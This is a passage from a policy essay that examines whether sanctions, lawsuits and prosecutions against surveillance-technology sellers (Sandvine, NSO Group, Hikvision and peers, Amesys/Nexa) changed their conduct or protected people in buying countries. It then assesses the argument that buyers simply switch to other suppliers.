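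AppLogic replied that neither it nor Sandvine did business in Egypt or owned hardware there. Sandvine devices could still be in Egypt, however, because a network operator that bought one owns it. In Pakistan, the replacement firewall at first ran partly on the old Sandvine equipment. The Citizen Lab's *Empty Promises?* (2024) quotes the lab's director, Ron Deibert, as saying in October 2024 that he could see Sandvine installations in several "very problematic countries" and expected them to stay for a while.

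AppLogic and the groups also disagree about who refused to talk. The groups say AppLogic called off meetings with Egyptian organisations at the last minute, citing staff safety. AppLogic says Access Now cancelled a meeting in October 2025.

Technical measurements could settle the question about the equipment, but the available ones are too early. *Egypt blocked independent media outlet Zawia3*, from OONI, a project that measures internet censorship with volunteers' devices, shows that the news site Zawia3 became inaccessible in mid-February 2025, six weeks before Sandvine's end date for government customers. On Telecom Egypt's network, something reset the connection just after the reader's device sent its first message. Qurium had seen similar resets in 2020, but OONI doesn't name a supplier. Repeating Qurium's test now would show whether the packets still carry Sandvine's identification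 numbers.

The listing clearly changed Sandvine, but there is no sign that Egyptians gained access to more news. Old Sandvine equipment, a replacement or some other method may be blocking the 630 sites. American officials judged the case by the company's conduct rather than by whether readers in Cairo could open Zawia3.

### NSO Group after five years

The United States listed NSO Group in November 2021, after governments had used its Pegasus spyware against officials, journalists and activists. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described the company as blacklisted by the US government in June 2026, more than four and a half years later. Sandvine, by contrast, spent less than eight months on the list.

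One likely reason is that Sandvine could drop repressive customers and still sell network management to telephone companies in democracies. NSO sells spyware to governments, and even democracies have misused it, so pulling out of particular countries would not remove the risk.

The most important court case was WhatsApp's suit against NSO over a 2019 campaign that used WhatsApp to send Pegasus to about 1,400 users. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the sum excessive and cut it to about $4 million, but she also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) gives the total as $4.4 million, probably because that figure includes the smaller compensatory award.

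The reduced award comes to roughly $3,100 for each targeted user, down from about $119,000 under the original award, and a seller could treat such a sum as a cost of doing business. The money goes to WhatsApp, not to the users.

The injunction should matter more than the reduced damages because it covers future conduct. But it protects only one service, and an operator can try to reach the same phone through another application. Enforcement also depends on someone detecting a breach and proving it. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, asked the court in June 2026 to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had disrupted new attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links.

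Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October because WhatsApp hadn't supplied "clear and convincing evidence". WhatsApp relied on the testimony of one Meta security engineer. Meta withheld the technical markers it had used to connect the accounts to NSO, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026). Hamilton called this "a calculated risk".

Meta's caution is understandable, since a spyware company that learns which traces reveal its software can remove them. Forensic laboratories face the same problem when they publish their methods. The ruling establishes only that WhatsApp failed to prove that NSO violated the injunction, not that NSO obeyed it. Unless courts find a way to test such evidence without showing it to the defendant's engineers, a company with a good detection system may repeatedly have to choose between winning a case and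 protecting its users.

American investors took control of NSO in October 2025, the same month as the injunction. If they want to sell in the United States, they have a strong reason to seek its removal from the list, and Sandvine's example shows that a new owner can help. By late 2026 NSO was still in business, bound by the injunction and not in contempt. Its customers seem to have kept access to Pegasus, which reached phones in Jordan and Serbia after the listing.

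### Did Hikvision sell less?

In October 2019 the United States added Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, among others, to its Entity List over China's repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The listing restricted the companies' access to American parts and software. It didn't stop a police force in Peru or Thailand from buying their cameras.

Exports could still have fallen indirectly. A camera maker that loses access to AI chips may offer a worse product, and foreign banks or city councils may avoid a company with a bad reputation. The Associated Press found that Nvidia stopped working with China's biggest surveillance companies because of sanctions. But Peterson and Hoffman's 2022 review of the American measures concluded that opaque supply chains made it unclear how well sanctions, export controls and investment bans were working.

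SenseTime and CloudWalk are described as exporters of software that can pick a face out of a crowd, and Dahua as the builder of complete surveillance platforms in Peru. An oil rig builder in the Emirates and a gym in Thailand used Megvii's software, which checks a single person's identity. These examples show that the companies had foreign customers, but not how many contracts they won after October 2019.

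The trade database that Beraja and colleagues built, which runs to 2021, allows a rough test of the listing's effect. A researcher could compare how many deals the listed Chinese companies announced before and after the listing with how many unlisted Chinese companies announced over the same period. The pandemic began a few months after the listing, so a simple before-and-after count would mix the effects of the two. Comparing listed with unlisted companies would partly correct for this, but a city that avoided Hikvision might have bought from an unlisted company instead, which would make the listing's effect look larger than it was.

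Until somebody does this, the case supports neither the claim that sanctions cut Chinese surveillance exports nor the claim that they failed to.

### Fifteen years of the Amesys case

The French case is the slowest and the only one here in which company managers face criminal charges. It concerns interception equipment that Amesys sold to Gaddafi's government and sales to Egypt by the same business, later renamed Nexa Technologies. Human Rights Watch dates the alleged abuses to the late 2000s and early 2010s.

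Rights groups filed a complaint in France in 2011. Ten years later a Paris court indicted four executives for "complicity in acts of torture". After an indictment in France, an investigating judge still has to decide whether to send the case to trial. The proceedings were still open in May 2026, and the executives deny the charges.

The charge is hard to prove because prosecutors have to connect a sale in France to torture in a Libyan prison and show what the managers knew about how the customer would use the equipment. A journalist's intercepted email in an interrogator's file would be good evidence of the connection, but weak evidence of what the managers had expected.

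Gaddafi had been dead for ten years when the indictments came. A conviction might still give victims recognition and make other managers more careful, but it can't affect the end user. The case also did not drive Nexa's executives out of the industry. They had also acquired Datafusion, a supplier of Pakistan's interception system.

Cases against sellers aren't always slow. The Greek case over Intellexa's spyware reached convictions in less than five years. The victim lived in Greece, where the case was tried, and investigators didn't have to collect evidence from a fallen dictatorship.

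| Seller | What triggered action | Measure | What the seller did | What is known about buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandvine | Censorship in Egypt | Entity List, February to October 2024 | Undertook to leave 56 countries; went through insolvency | Egypt still blocks at least 630 sites, by unknown means |
| NSO Group | Spying on officials, journalists and activists; attacks on WhatsApp users | Entity List from 2021; damages and injunction in 2025 | Stayed in business under new owners | Pegasus was still in use in 2026 |
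| Hikvision, SenseTime and others | Repression in Xinjiang | Entity List from 2019 | Kept foreign customers; sales trend unclear | No before-and-after comparison |
| Amesys and Nexa | Spying in Libya and Egypt | Criminal charges in 2021 | Executives deny the charges; some stayed in the industry | Gaddafi's government fell before the charges |

### If we don't sell it, someone else will

Sellers and some officials argue that refusing a sale changes only which company supplies the technology. The strongest form of this substitution argument makes three claims. The first is that the buyer has already decided to watch its citizens and has the money to do it. The second is that several foreign companies can supply something close enough. The third is that the contract will go to a supplier with lower standards, so a democracy loses the chance to attach conditions, train the operators or cut off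 updates. If all three are true, the democracy that refuses loses jobs and influence, and people in the buying country may be worse off.

There is good evidence that other suppliers exist. Atlantic Council's *Surveillance Technology at the Fair* (2021) describes a market in which private firms sell interception and intrusion tools to both NATO allies and their adversaries. In the trade data, autocracies and weak democracies made most of their surveillance AI deals with countries other than China and the United States, so a replacement supplier could easily come from another democracy. AppLogic says it is the only networking vendor that has chosen to limit its business to democracies. If that is right, all its competitors are free to approach the customers it gave up.

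At least one customer seems to have turned to a supplier from an authoritarian state after its previous supplier withdrew. CNews' *VAS Experts заместила американскую Sandvine в сети оператора связи из Азии* (2026) reports that the Russian company VAS Experts replaced Sandvine's system at an Asian telephone operator with more than 3 million subscribers. The operator began looking for an alternative when support for the Sandvine system ended. The new system handles traffic at up to 300 gigabits per second and records individual users' activity. The account comes from VAS Experts, which has an interest in advertising the sale, and it names neither the operator nor the country. It also doesn't show whether the authorities use the records for surveillance, since operators keep them for billing and planning too.

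Pakistan's change to Geedge came before the listing, but it supports the claim that the substitute can be more dangerous than the original.

Evidence that sellers in democracies replace each other is more circumstantial, such as Circles' Bulgarian licences for countries missing from Israel's shortened list.

Defenders of refusals usually reply that a refusal still delays the buyer, raises its expenses and leaves it with a worse system. The Russian case partly supports this. Because a company stopped providing support, the Asian operator had to find a new supplier, install new servers and connect them to its existing systems. In Pakistan, though, the gap between suppliers was less than a year.

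The value of a delay depends on when it falls and what replaces the refused product. Suppose a ministry plans to use a firewall for five years, and an export refusal delays it by nine months, removing 15% of the planned surveillance. If an election takes place in those nine months, the opposition can organise and publish when it matters most. But if the replacement can block VPNs and the refused product couldn't, people will be worse off for the other 51 months. A licensing office that justifies a refusal by the delay it causes should therefore find out what the likely substitute can do, as well as how long it would take to arrive.

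Quality matters most for tools that depend on secret flaws in phones, because fewer companies can keep finding new flaws than can make a camera or a traffic filter. Cellebrite's withdrawal from Russia may therefore have hurt the police there only once the tools they kept were out of date. The argument that buyers can switch to other sellers is stronger for cameras and network equipment, because many companies make adequate products.

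Sellers rarely use the influence they have over customers, so the claim that refusing a sale sacrifices influence is the weakest part of the argument against refusing. Sandvine was still serving the Egyptian government four years after Qurium published its findings, and an American sanction, rather than the company's own contracts, ended the relationship. A seller that inspected logs and withheld updates from abusive customers would have a better claim to be the safer supplier.

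A government may also refuse a sale because it doesn't want its own companies to take part in repression. That reason holds even if the buyer gets equivalent technology from another seller, but then the government shouldn't claim that the refusal protected anyone.

### What four famous cases can't show

All these sellers are publicly known because researchers or journalists exposed them. The cases leave out companies that leave quietly after a warning from officials, and those that change their name and carry on before anyone investigates, so they can't show how often sanctions work.

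Sandvine was also unusual in ways that made success more likely. It had heavy debts, needed American goods, and earned more than half of its revenue in countries where it could stay. It could also afford Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, to help plan its reforms and argue its case to US officials. Hikvision has a large home market and government support, so the same listing gave it much less reason to change.

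None of the cases has a comparison group. Sandvine's revenue might have fallen anyway, and Egypt might have changed its censorship equipment for technical reasons. To isolate a sanction's effect, a researcher needs similar sellers or buyers that the sanction didn't affect.

Sandvine's exit may offer a way to test whether people are better protected when a seller leaves a country. AppLogic says it decides which countries to avoid using independent measures such as the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index and Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom. Some of the countries it left probably scored only slightly lower than some where it stayed. With the full list of countries it left, a researcher could compare OONI's measurements of blocked sites in the two groups before 2024 and after 2025, and use Qurium's method to identify the equipment doing the blocking. If blocking fell only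 where Sandvine had left, the exit probably protected people. If it continued at the same rate on another company's equipment, the substitution argument would have better support than any of these cases gives it.
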